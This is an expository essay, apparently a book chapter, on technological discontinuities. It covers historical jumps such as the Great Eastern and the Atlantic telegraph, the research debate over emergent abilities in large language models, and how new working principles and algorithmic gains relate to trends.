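The *Great Eastern*, Brunel's iron steamship, was launched in 1858 and was about six times the size of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. That comparison is reasonable, because the largest ship in the world three years earlier, the liner *Persia*, was only slightly bigger than those warships. The warships' capacity had grown by about 0.4 per cent a year since 1637. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of that exponential trend in capacity and 407 years ahead in weight.

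The warships' percentage growth rate kept rising, though, so a hyperbola fits their growth better than a constant-percentage trend. Such a curve would become infinite on a definite date, about 1869 for capacity. On the hyperbolic trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead in capacity and 13 in weight.

The *Great Eastern* was one of the great leaps in shipbuilding, but it gets a small number here because the trend predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869. No ship launched in 1858 can be more than 11 years ahead of that trend. A ship a hundred times larger would have had almost the same result, so the number is little help in judging the ship. The hyperbola also failed as a forecast, since shipbuilders took until 1899 to exceed the *Great Eastern*'s length and until 1901 to exceed its tonnage.

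Those dates suggest another way to measure a jump, which is to count the years until others catch up. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* does this for ship length and gets 41 years. The method needs no curve, but nobody can apply it until others have caught up, and the result depends on how hard they try.

Sempere found the same problem of fit in records for travelling around the world. In 1961 the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin circled the Earth in under two hours. If progress is measured in hours saved, the flight was about one year ahead of the trend, because the record had been falling by about six hours a year. If each halving of the time counts as the same amount of progress, it was 27.5 years ahead. The second measure is more sensible here, because a record that kept falling by six hours a year would soon have dropped below zero, which is impossible.

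A technology can be centuries ahead of the trend on a metric that its customers don't care much about. The *Great Eastern*, for example, did badly as a business. Its owners expected $700,000 from its first American venture and took in $120,000. They never filled its cargo holds, and in 1864 they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

### The Atlantic telegraph

Until 1858 every message between Europe and North America went by ship, and a fast steamer took about nine days. The first Atlantic cable lasted only six weeks, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. Its operators needed 16 hours to send a 98-word message.

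At that rate of about six words an hour, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message, and on that metric the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend. If it had chosen a long newspaper article instead, it would have found no progress. Both results are correct, but a merchant who wanted to know the price of cotton in New York would have cared about the first.

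As with the 1919 flight, the size of the jump depends on the trend chosen for ships. The record speed for a steamship rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to about 14 in 1856, and the short message crossed at the equivalent of roughly 450 knots. AI Impacts treated the ships' progress as linear, but treating it as steady percentage growth would put the cable only about 200 years ahead. Korzekwa notes that nobody could have known at the time which description was right, and that only later voyages showed the overall trend to be linear. So the figure that best describes what happened differs from the one that best measures how surprised a careful forecaster should have been in 1858. AI Impacts mostly chose to describe what happened, partly to avoid guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought.

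The second cable, laid in 1866, carried six to eight words a minute, according to Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity*. A ship could now beat the telegraph only with a message of about 80,000 words or more, the length of a novel. The calculation puts this cable 1,335 years ahead of the trend that included the first one. But the first cable had been exceptionally bad, and Korzekwa observes that the second performed about as well as a typical good cable of its day. Someone who understood telegraphy would have expected an improvement of roughly that size once a company laid a sound cable across the ocean, but would not have known when a company would raise the money to try again.

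### Important advances without a jump

AI Impacts found that penicillin, an obvious candidate for a leap in medicine, did not produce a jump of even ten years' progress at the earlier rate in American syphilis cases or deaths. Syphilis was one of the drug's main early uses. Deaths fell by about 90 per cent between 1945 and 1967, but the steepest part of the fall seems to have begun slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Grace looked briefly at the medical literature and found that penicillin did not seem much more effective than the previous drug in patients who actually took it.

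Penicillin was far less unpleasant, however, so more patients were likely to finish their treatment. A broader measure that included the cost and misery of treatment would probably reflect this, but treatment had already been improving rapidly by that measure. Not long before, doctors had been treating syphilis with mercury and by deliberately infecting patients with malaria. Penicillin may still have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections, which AI Impacts did not examine.

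AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in photographs, won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and helped to start the present boom in AI. Grace describes it as only a few years ahead of the previous trend, but that trend was very short. The winning programs made errors on about 28.2 per cent of the images in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011, and AlexNet made errors on about 16.4 per cent. At the earlier rate of improvement, 2.4 points a year, AlexNet was about three years ahead. A program that made no errors would have been less than ten years ahead, so on a linear trend no entry could have counted as a discontinuity.

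AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which do not have this ceiling, and again found no jump of ten years' progress. That is better evidence, but two earlier contests are still little data for estimating a trend. AlexNet became important largely because of what other researchers later did with its method, which the 2012 score could not have measured.

The chess record is much longer. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by their results against one another, and AI Impacts followed the best rating from 1984 to 2018. No point was ten years ahead of the trend. Grace found the trend so smooth that a point four years ahead of it, in 2008, stood out. Over the same decades, chess programs went from losing to strong amateurs to beating every human player. That was a very large change for anyone who played against them, and it happened without a break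 in the curve. The survey included only two AI trends, image recognition and chess, which is too few to establish that progress in AI is generally smooth.

### Objections to counting in years

Some readers of the survey thought calendar years were the wrong unit. A technology that already improves quickly needs a much bigger jump to get a century ahead. At the growth rate of the old warships, a ship about 50 per cent larger than the last would be enough. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years from 1970 to 2020, so a chip a century ahead would need about a quadrillion times as many as the one before. One reader suggested measuring jumps against the general pace of technology instead, and suspected that AlexNet would then qualify.

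The results provide some support for this objection. Of the nine robust events since 1900, seven had happened by 1960, although many technologies have improved faster since then. The survey therefore probably understates how abrupt recent inventions were for their fields. Years are still the right unit for someone who has to prepare for a technology by a certain date, because if it arrives three years early, they lose three years of preparation, whatever the field's usual pace.

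Other readers asked why the research included so few examples from outside Europe and North America, such as China's treasure fleets or the cities of Mesoamerica. The researchers replied that sources from before about 1700 or 1800 were often vague or contradicted one another. Even when they knew how good a technology was at one date, they often could not reconstruct its earlier progress. The cluster of jumps after 1800 may be partly due to better record-keeping.

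A broader criticism is that almost anything looks continuous to a historian with enough archives, hindsight and freedom to choose the metric. One answer is that AI Impacts went through a lot of archives and still found ten very large jumps. If hindsight does make jumps look smaller, the true number should be higher, whereas choosing cases already suspected of being jumps biases the count upward.

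The same critic also asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted contact with the outside world for more than two centuries. The steam warships that an American squadron brought to Japan in 1853 were ordinary to the American navy, but the Japanese officials who had to respond to them had not watched any of the steps that led to them.

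## Abilities that appear at a threshold

Engineers gradually increased the range of aeroplanes until one could cross the Atlantic without stopping. Many AI researchers think that making language models larger gives them new abilities in the same way. Since 2022 they have argued about how suddenly these abilities appear, and how much of the apparent suddenness comes from the tests used to measure them.

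### More is different

The slogan for this idea, "More Is Different", is the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that scientists cannot work out what a huge number of particles will do by simply extrapolating from the properties of a few. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a research survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), quotes his statement that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Biology rests on chemistry and chemistry on physics, but biologists still need their own concepts and laws.

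In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's idea to AI. He uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only when the change is sharp.

A small amount of uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, starts a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. If every 100 splits cause 99 more, the reaction dies out, but if they cause 101 more, it is about 21,000 times as strong after a thousand rounds. The ratio of new splits to old ones rises smoothly with the amount of uranium, but the reaction switches from dying out to growing when the ratio passes 1.

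In Steinhardt's DNA example, a calcium atom is too small to hold much information, while a long molecule can encode a genome. The example has no threshold, because DNA's capacity grows in proportion to its length. DNA has four letters, so each position stores two bits, and a strand twice as long stores twice as much. The example also involves more than size. A large lump of calcium can't encode a genome, because a genome needs different units in a definite order.

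Steinhardt thought that sharp changes were becoming more common in AI and cited four cases as evidence, dating them to around 1995, around 2015, 2020 and 2021. If that pattern continued, a forecaster who trusted trends would have to expect trends to break more often. But four cases picked by one person are weak evidence of a trend, and Steinhardt acknowledged that recent events may have been easier to think of.

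### The 2022 list

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, adapted Steinhardt's definition. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On their charts, the score stays near the level of random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work and measured size both by training compute and by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some of their examples were:

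| Task | First model to beat chance clearly | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

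On Word in Context, the last row, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the design, since GPT-3 predicts text in one direction only, and they proposed training a model of similar size that could use the words on both sides of a given word. PaLM kept the one-directional design and passed the test once Google had made it large enough. On this test, the apparent limit of the design was a superficial difference in kind that more scale could remove.

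The thresholds in the table depend on the model and are not fixed properties of the tasks. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, although GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had failed with more than twice as many. Better training data may be one reason. One group found that training a model to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The number of parameters is therefore probably not the underlying quantity, or at least not the whole of it.

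The word "ability" also overstates some of these results. Berti and colleagues give GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition as 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. The table lists the 13-billion model as the first success, although it was far too unreliable to use for addition.

### How a metric can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. A language model writes an answer one symbol at a time. Suppose a task needs 20 symbols, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*²⁰.

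| Each symbol right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 10 |
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

If a developer counts an answer as correct only when every symbol is right, the model's score barely rises while its accuracy on each symbol improves from 50 to 80 per cent. Most of the rise comes after accuracy on each symbol passes 90 per cent. If the developer counts wrong symbols instead, the same model appears to improve steadily.

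GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show the effect on real data. Models of three increasing sizes scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent on whole answers. If each answer has three digits and mistakes in the digits are independent, those scores correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent on each digit. The whole-answer score gained about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and about 19 between the last two, while the per-digit gain fell from about 19 points per doubling to about 13.

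Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent. One wrong carry can spoil several digits, and when mistakes cluster, more answers are free of them than there would be if mistakes were independent. So the formula is a rough guide to the shape of the curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran their own tests of GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they replaced accuracy with token edit distance, which counts the symbols someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, the sharp rise in performance became gradual. They then generated more test questions and found that even the small models got whole answers right more often than chance. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

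Schaeffer and colleagues drew their wider evidence from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from hundreds of researchers. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model rates the right option in a multiple-choice question as the most likely. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps they were examining disappeared.

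Schaeffer and colleagues could produce jumps as well as remove them. Image-recognition networks had improved smoothly with size, but they showed a sudden "ability" when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. They add that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would show a jump by chance. They put the number at about a million, but their figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, which is still enough to support the argument.

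Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism in 2022, when they warned that exact matching, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, could make a series of small improvements look like a jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they assigned higher probabilities to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this kind of scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where the model only has to pick the right category or option. The rising probabilities also did not predict when the scores would rise.

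### When the whole answer matters

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 may be closer than −2.591, it is no more useful. Berti and colleagues point out that token edit distance also doesn't measure closeness well. If the right answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, only one symbol is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

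A gradual improvement can cross a threshold for one user but not for another. Suppose a clerk uses a model to fill in 20 boxes on a customs form, and officials reject any form with a mistake. If the clerk sends the forms off unread, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time on each box is nearly useless, but one that is right 99 per cent of the time is fairly useful. If the clerk checks every form, the benefit grows more gradually, and even an improvement from 80 to 90 per cent halves the corrections per form, from four to two on average.

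*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) notes that reasoning often requires a chain of correct steps, and one mistake can send the rest off course. The essay compares the model to an athlete in training whose jumps get steadily higher, but who starts to clear a one-metre hurdle quite suddenly. A coach can see this coming by measuring the height of each jump. Progress on many real tasks is harder to measure because nobody knows how to divide the work into steps until someone has solved it.

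Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when, and that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. The per-symbol table makes such predictions possible only for tasks where the forecaster knows how many things have to go right and how quickly each is improving.

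### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Some jumps remain even when researchers give partial credit. Wei's examples include transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss curve also bends sharply at a certain model size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls as the model gives higher probability to the symbols that come next. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported cases are mirages, and they agree that some abilities may truly appear abruptly.

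Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence for smoothness also has gaps. They had access to GPT-3 models of four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. With sizes that far apart, they could show that performance improved under some metric, but not how it changed in between. Berti and colleagues also object to the cut-off used to search BIG-Bench for candidates, which was an "emergence score" above 100. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get only 8.5. Berti and colleagues suggest counting scores of 20 or more, though this would still exclude their own example.

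In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues looked for a better predictor of abilities than model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and gave them twelve tests at intervals during training. On several tests, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise. That level was much the same for all three model sizes. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the turning point remained when the researchers measured performance by the Brier score or by the probability the model gave to the right option.

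This result would explain why the thresholds in the 2022 list kept moving. A smaller model with better data or longer training can reach the same loss as a larger one, and should have the same abilities. But loss cannot explain everything. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do after a change in the kind of text involved.

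Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and tested how many of the invented facts a model learned. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the training data, the model memorised almost nothing, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The threshold also appeared in the model's loss, a continuous measure of prediction error, so all-or-nothing marking cannot have caused it.

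### The same training with different results

Most charts of emergent abilities show one model at each size. But training involves chance, because developers usually start from random parameter values and present the text in random order. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured how much this matters by training small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 random starts at each size, and testing them on 40-digit numbers.

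At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that mostly could not, although their data and settings were identical. In a companion experiment on counting, with 250 random starts per size, one start produced a sharp jump on the usual chart and another produced nearly a straight line. A researcher who trained only one series of models could have reported either result in good faith.

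As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. Suppose successful models score 90 per cent, failures score zero, and the chance of success rises from 30 to 70 per cent between two model sizes. The average score then rises from 27 to 63 per cent, while the most common score goes from zero to 90.

There was still a real threshold, but at a much smaller size than the one where most runs succeeded. The addition models needed at least three layers, the successive stages in which a network processes its input. No model with fewer layers learned to add longer numbers, but some with three did. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would have overestimated the size the task requires.

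Because they could not train a large language model from scratch hundreds of times, Zhao and colleagues took two already trained models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last part of each to random values. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions, then trained the resulting copies on that mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups. Above 20 per cent, all of them scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. The larger model needed fewer questions to reach that level reliably.

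The models also fell into two groups when measured by loss, so the marking scheme did not create the split. But the ability that separated them was modest: answering in the multiple-choice format. Guessing on MMLU earns 25 per cent, and the models near zero scored less because they did not use that format at all. The experiment shows that learning a format can be all-or-nothing for a small model. It is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, and it was deliberately set near the threshold, where a split was expected.

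In another study that Berti and colleagues review, Sun and Wang (2025) took the opposite approach and compared existing models, 1,186 on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Scores on all twelve changed continuously with model size, without a sharp transition, and on some benchmarks they fell among the largest models. This is good evidence against a universal size at which an ability appears. It is weaker evidence about individual model families, because if scores in each family jumped at a different size, the average across families would still be smooth.

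*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the metric, the test questions or the prompt changes, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it.

Whether an ability appears can depend heavily on the prompt. Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks in 2023. When the prompt contained no worked examples, Lu and colleagues found emergent abilities on only two tasks, one that relied on memory and one that relied on grammar. Many of the separate abilities on the 2022 list may therefore have been a single ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Much stronger models have appeared since these tests.

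### A stricter meaning of "emergence"

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think that both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. They say that in the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole becomes possible. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without following any molecule. They think this is what Anderson meant by "different". Abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may go from failing to working perfectly when its author adds the last loop, which is an abrupt change but not an emergent one.

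"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes two sources of complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals and fluids, it comes from many simple parts following simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of it comes from a complicated environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters to fit an enormous quantity of human writing, so a surprising ability may reflect something already in the text. This makes it hard to tell emergence from very elaborate programming by behaviour alone.

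Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone uses the word:

- adding more parts creates an organisation that allows a simpler description;
- a rapid change in the system creates such an organisation;
- the model compresses information internally and uses the compressed form;
- the model discovers a small set of building blocks from which it can represent many cases;
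- what the model has learned from one task helps it with different ones.

They found promising evidence in a few systems but considered it incomplete. For example, a model trained only on moves in the board game Othello seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board, but later researchers suspected it was using many separate rules of thumb. Berti and colleagues accept the stricter standard and say that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue.

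Officials can prepare for a dangerous ability before this question is settled, because a model that has the ability is dangerous whatever the mechanism. The stricter meaning is more useful for predicting how far an ability extends. A model that adds by a general method should be able to do sums it has never seen. If it relies instead on many stored sums and shortcuts, it may fail on slightly longer ones, even with the same score on the original test.

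### Tests from the study of children

Psychologists had a similar dispute long before language models existed. Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops in stages. A young child who watches someone pour juice from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one often says there is now more juice, while an older child knows the amount is the same. The average score on this task rises smoothly with age, but it would do so even if each child changed overnight, because children change at different ages.

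In 1992, Van der Maas and Molenaar, in *Stagewise cognitive development*, drew a set of tests for such changes from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual changes in causes can produce sudden changes in outcomes. Its simplest useful model for this purpose is the cusp. Let *x* be a child's level of performance and *a* the strength of whatever pushes the child towards the new way of thinking. In one version, the child's performance settles only at levels where

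*a* = *x*³ − 3*x*

and levels between −1 and 1 are unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge. Four tests follow from this equation:

- **Sudden jump.** As *a* rises slowly, *x* creeps up to −1. When *a* passes 2, there is no stable level nearby, and *x* jumps to 2.
- **Two separate groups.** While *a* is between −2 and 2, both a low and a high level are stable, so similar children can have very different scores.
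- **An empty middle.** No child stays between −1 and 1 for long.
- **Dependence on direction.** The upward jump happens at *a* = 2. If *a* then falls, the child keeps the new level until *a* reaches −2. Physicists call this hysteresis.

The 3 in the equation is the value of a second cause, which can also vary. If it falls to zero or below, all four signs disappear and *x* changes smoothly, much as water at high enough pressure can turn into vapour without boiling. Van der Maas and Molenaar applied the cusp to problems like the one with the juice in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*. In 2001 Jansen and van der Maas reported a transition of this type in children learning to predict which way a balance scale will tip.

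In the 1990s, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar also applied the tests to a small neural network that was learning the same balance-scale problems (*On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*). For language models, the sudden jump has been by far the most common test, but it is the least informative of the four because the choice of metric can create a jump. The best examples do not depend on scoring the model's answers. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), for instance, reports that two internal measures of a 1.4-billion-parameter model jumped together early in training.

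Zhao and colleagues' experiments provide the second test. They used the dip test, a standard statistical check of how far a set of results departs from the nearest pattern with a single peak. For the smaller Qwen model trained on 10 per cent MMLU questions, a departure this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The split also appeared in the loss, which rules out the simplest objection.

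Their results on the empty middle are mixed. In a third experiment, they trained small models to turn statements into questions, a task for which a model could learn either the correct rule of English grammar or a simpler false one. Most of the six-layer models scored 100 per cent on the sentences that distinguish the two rules, and some scored zero. But three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent, so the middle was empty only for the larger models. A finished model's score also cannot show whether the middle is unstable. To test that, someone would have to start with a model that scores in the middle and see whether further training moves its score away.

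Much simpler systems provide evidence for dependence on direction. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks trained with a penalty for large parameter values. If the penalty is high enough, the network stops learning anything useful. The researchers raised the penalty step by step while continuing to train the same network, and compared it with new networks trained from scratch at each setting. The continued network stayed accurate at penalties where new networks had begun to fail. Near the transition, only some of the new networks succeeded, which is the second sign again. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) reports full hysteresis loops in another type of network when researchers pushed it from one learned pattern towards another and back.

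The size of a language model is harder to reverse. Researchers first saw instruction following at 68 billion parameters and later kept it at 11 billion, which looks a little like hysteresis. But they had changed the design and the training between the two, and the test requires everything else to stay the same. A fairer experiment would shrink a finished model gradually and compare the size at which it loses an ability with the size at which new models, trained in the same way, acquire it. Work on compression comes closest. Berti and colleagues report that when engineers store a model's parameters with less and less precision, its performance holds up at first and then collapses, and that larger models can lose more precision before this happens.

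## A new working principle

A technology can also gain a new ability from a new working principle, which means it does its job by a different physical effect or method rather than by crossing a threshold in something it already had. A room fan cools people by moving air over their skin, while an air conditioner circulates a fluid that picks up heat indoors and releases it outside. The air conditioner can therefore cool the air itself, which a fan cannot do at any speed.

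As with the Vimy, whether the principle is new depends on the comparison. An engineer who designs electric motors might see nothing new in the air conditioner, because fans also contain electric motors.

### Paradigms, skills and arrangements

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) borrowed the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. A technological paradigm is a shared way of solving a set of problems, based on particular scientific principles and materials. Engineers who share one tend to agree on which improvements are worth pursuing, and their ordinary progress forms a trajectory. For propeller aeroplanes, the trajectory consisted of more powerful engines and better blades. Dosi associates continuous progress with movement along a trajectory, and discontinuities with a new paradigm.

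Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson looked instead at what an innovation does to people's skills. A competence-destroying discontinuity makes existing expertise obsolete, as quartz watches did with the skills of mechanical watchmakers. A competence-enhancing one builds on existing expertise, as Thomas Edison's long kiln did by letting manufacturers produce far more cement using what they already knew about rotating kilns. They tested the idea on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of their 1986 article.

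In *Radical Innovation*, Utterback (1993) combined cases from several researchers to get 46 discontinuities. Newcomers to an industry introduced 23 of the 29 that made existing skills obsolete, but only 4 of the 17 that built on those skills. The contrast is large, but the researchers had picked striking cases, and people who sort innovations this way usually already know which companies failed.

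Whether a technology makes existing skills obsolete is also an unreliable sign of a new principle. Utterback lists the jet engine as competence-destroying, because makers of piston engines had to learn a different technology. Airlines, however, could use jets without knowing how to build them. According to AcaWiki, Tushman and Anderson found no competence-destroying innovations among airlines, even though airlines went from propellers to jets in the same period.

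Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish a product's parts from the way they fit together. Each part embodies a core concept, such as using an electric motor to turn a blade. This gives four types of innovation:

- **Incremental:** both the concepts and the links between parts stay the same, as when a maker of ceiling fans improves the blades.
- **Modular:** a concept changes but the links do not, as when a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone.
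- **Architectural:** the concepts stay the same but the links change, as when the maker of ceiling fans builds a portable one.
- **Radical:** both change, as in central air conditioning. (This is a looser use of "radical" than Adler's.)

Henderson and Clark add that these are matters of degree. A product usually relies on several principles, and an innovation may replace only some of them.

Their main evidence comes from photolithographic aligners, which position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to make computer chips. The core concepts hardly changed between the 1960s and 1986, but the smallest feature the machines could print shrank from 15 or 20 microns to less than half a micron. Manufacturers also rearranged the machine's parts four times, and each time the leading company lost its position.

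One of these changes, leaving a small gap between the mask and the wafer, looked trivial. In the original design, the mask touched the wafer and could damage it. The mechanism that sets the gap in a proximity aligner has to be extremely accurate and work well with everything around it. Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market for the older machines in 1973, slightly modified its existing mechanism. Its engineers examined Canon's rival machine, judged it a copy of their own and missed the redesigned mechanism. Canon took 67 per cent of proximity aligner sales and Kasper took 8 per cent.

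So experts can look at every part of a machine and still miss an important change in how it works. The same could easily happen with AI models, since two models may contain the same types of component but differ in how training has connected them.

### A new principle without a jump

Dosi's scheme links a new principle to a break in progress, but either can occur without the other:

| | Large jump in the metric | No large jump |
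|---|---|---|
| **New principle** | Nuclear weapons (explosive strength per kilogram) | Penicillin (American deaths from syphilis) |
| **Same principle** | The *Great Eastern* (size of ship) | Chess programs from 1984 to 2018 (playing strength) |

The *Great Eastern* was an iron steamship like others of its time, but several times larger. The chess programs worked throughout mainly by searching possible moves and scoring the resulting positions. Penicillin, by contrast, stops bacteria from building their cell walls. The standard drugs before it were arsenic compounds. Four chosen cases can show that all the combinations exist, but not how common each is.

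The longest candidate for a smooth trend across changing principles comes from infantry weapons. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, collected data on more than 120 weapons, including bows, crossbows, muskets, rifles and assault rifles. A bow stores the archer's effort in bent wood, while a gun uses the pressure of burning powder, so the principle certainly changed. Kott and colleagues combined four properties into a single score:

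score = 0.0000011 × *V*² × *D*^2.35 × *M*^0.61 × *R*^0.39

Here *V* is the speed of the projectile in metres per second, *D* the effective range in metres, *M* the projectile's mass in kilograms and *R* the number of shots a minute. From about 1200 to the present, the score follows a smooth curve that gets steeper with time. The curve accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the score.

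This is less impressive than it sounds, because Kott and colleagues chose the weights and the curve together to find a regular trend. Projectile energy, a more obvious metric, follows no simple trend over the same centuries. When they assumed ordinary exponential growth, the fit gave the rate of fire almost no weight, and they rejected that result as implausible. They also tried two exponential trends with a break in 1832, around the time of several major improvements in firearms. That version fitted slightly better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but forecast less accurately in their tests. They do not claim that the score measures how good a weapon is.

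Individual weapons also fall far from the curve. By the formula, a longbow from 1180 scores about six times as high as a handgonne (an early hand-held gun) from 1350. The gun's ball left the barrel at three times the speed of the arrow, but the gun had a third of the bow's effective range and fired a tenth as often. Even the Brown Bess musket of 1722 had the same effective range as the longbow, 75 metres.

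Slow starts like this help explain how a trend can continue through a change of principle. If a new method is worse at first, most people keep using the old one until the new one is about as good, so the record shows no jump when they switch. Nuclear weapons had no slow start, because even the first ones were far more powerful than TNT for their weight.

### Constant factors and exponents

A new AI method can be worth much more to a developer with a lot of compute than to one with little. Researchers usually describe the effect of compute with a power law. Suppose a model's error, meaning the part that more training could remove, is proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the compute used to train the model. A developer could improve on this in two ways.

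A constant-factor gain saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If a better training procedure needs only a quarter of the compute to reach the same result, that is true for a student with one processor and for a company with a hundred thousand.

A better exponent changes how quickly the error falls. Suppose a new method's error falls as *C*^−0.06 and the two methods are equally good at *C* = 1. To match the new method, someone using the old one needs an amount of compute *C*′ such that

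*C*′^0.05 = *C*^0.06, so *C*′ = *C*^1.2

The gain is therefore *C*′/*C* = *C*^0.2, which grows with scale:

| Compute, relative to the point where the methods are equal | Gain from a constant factor | Gain from the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 4 times | A quarter (the new method is worse) |
| Equal | 4 times | None |
| A thousandfold | 4 times | 4 times |
| A millionfold | 4 times | 16 times |

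The difference in error is much less dramatic. After a millionfold increase in scale, the old method still has 50 per cent of its starting error and the new one has 44 per cent. But the old method would need 16 times as much compute to reach 44 per cent.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which past improvements were of each type. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested many of these improvements on small models, they could account for only a small part of that gain. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.9.

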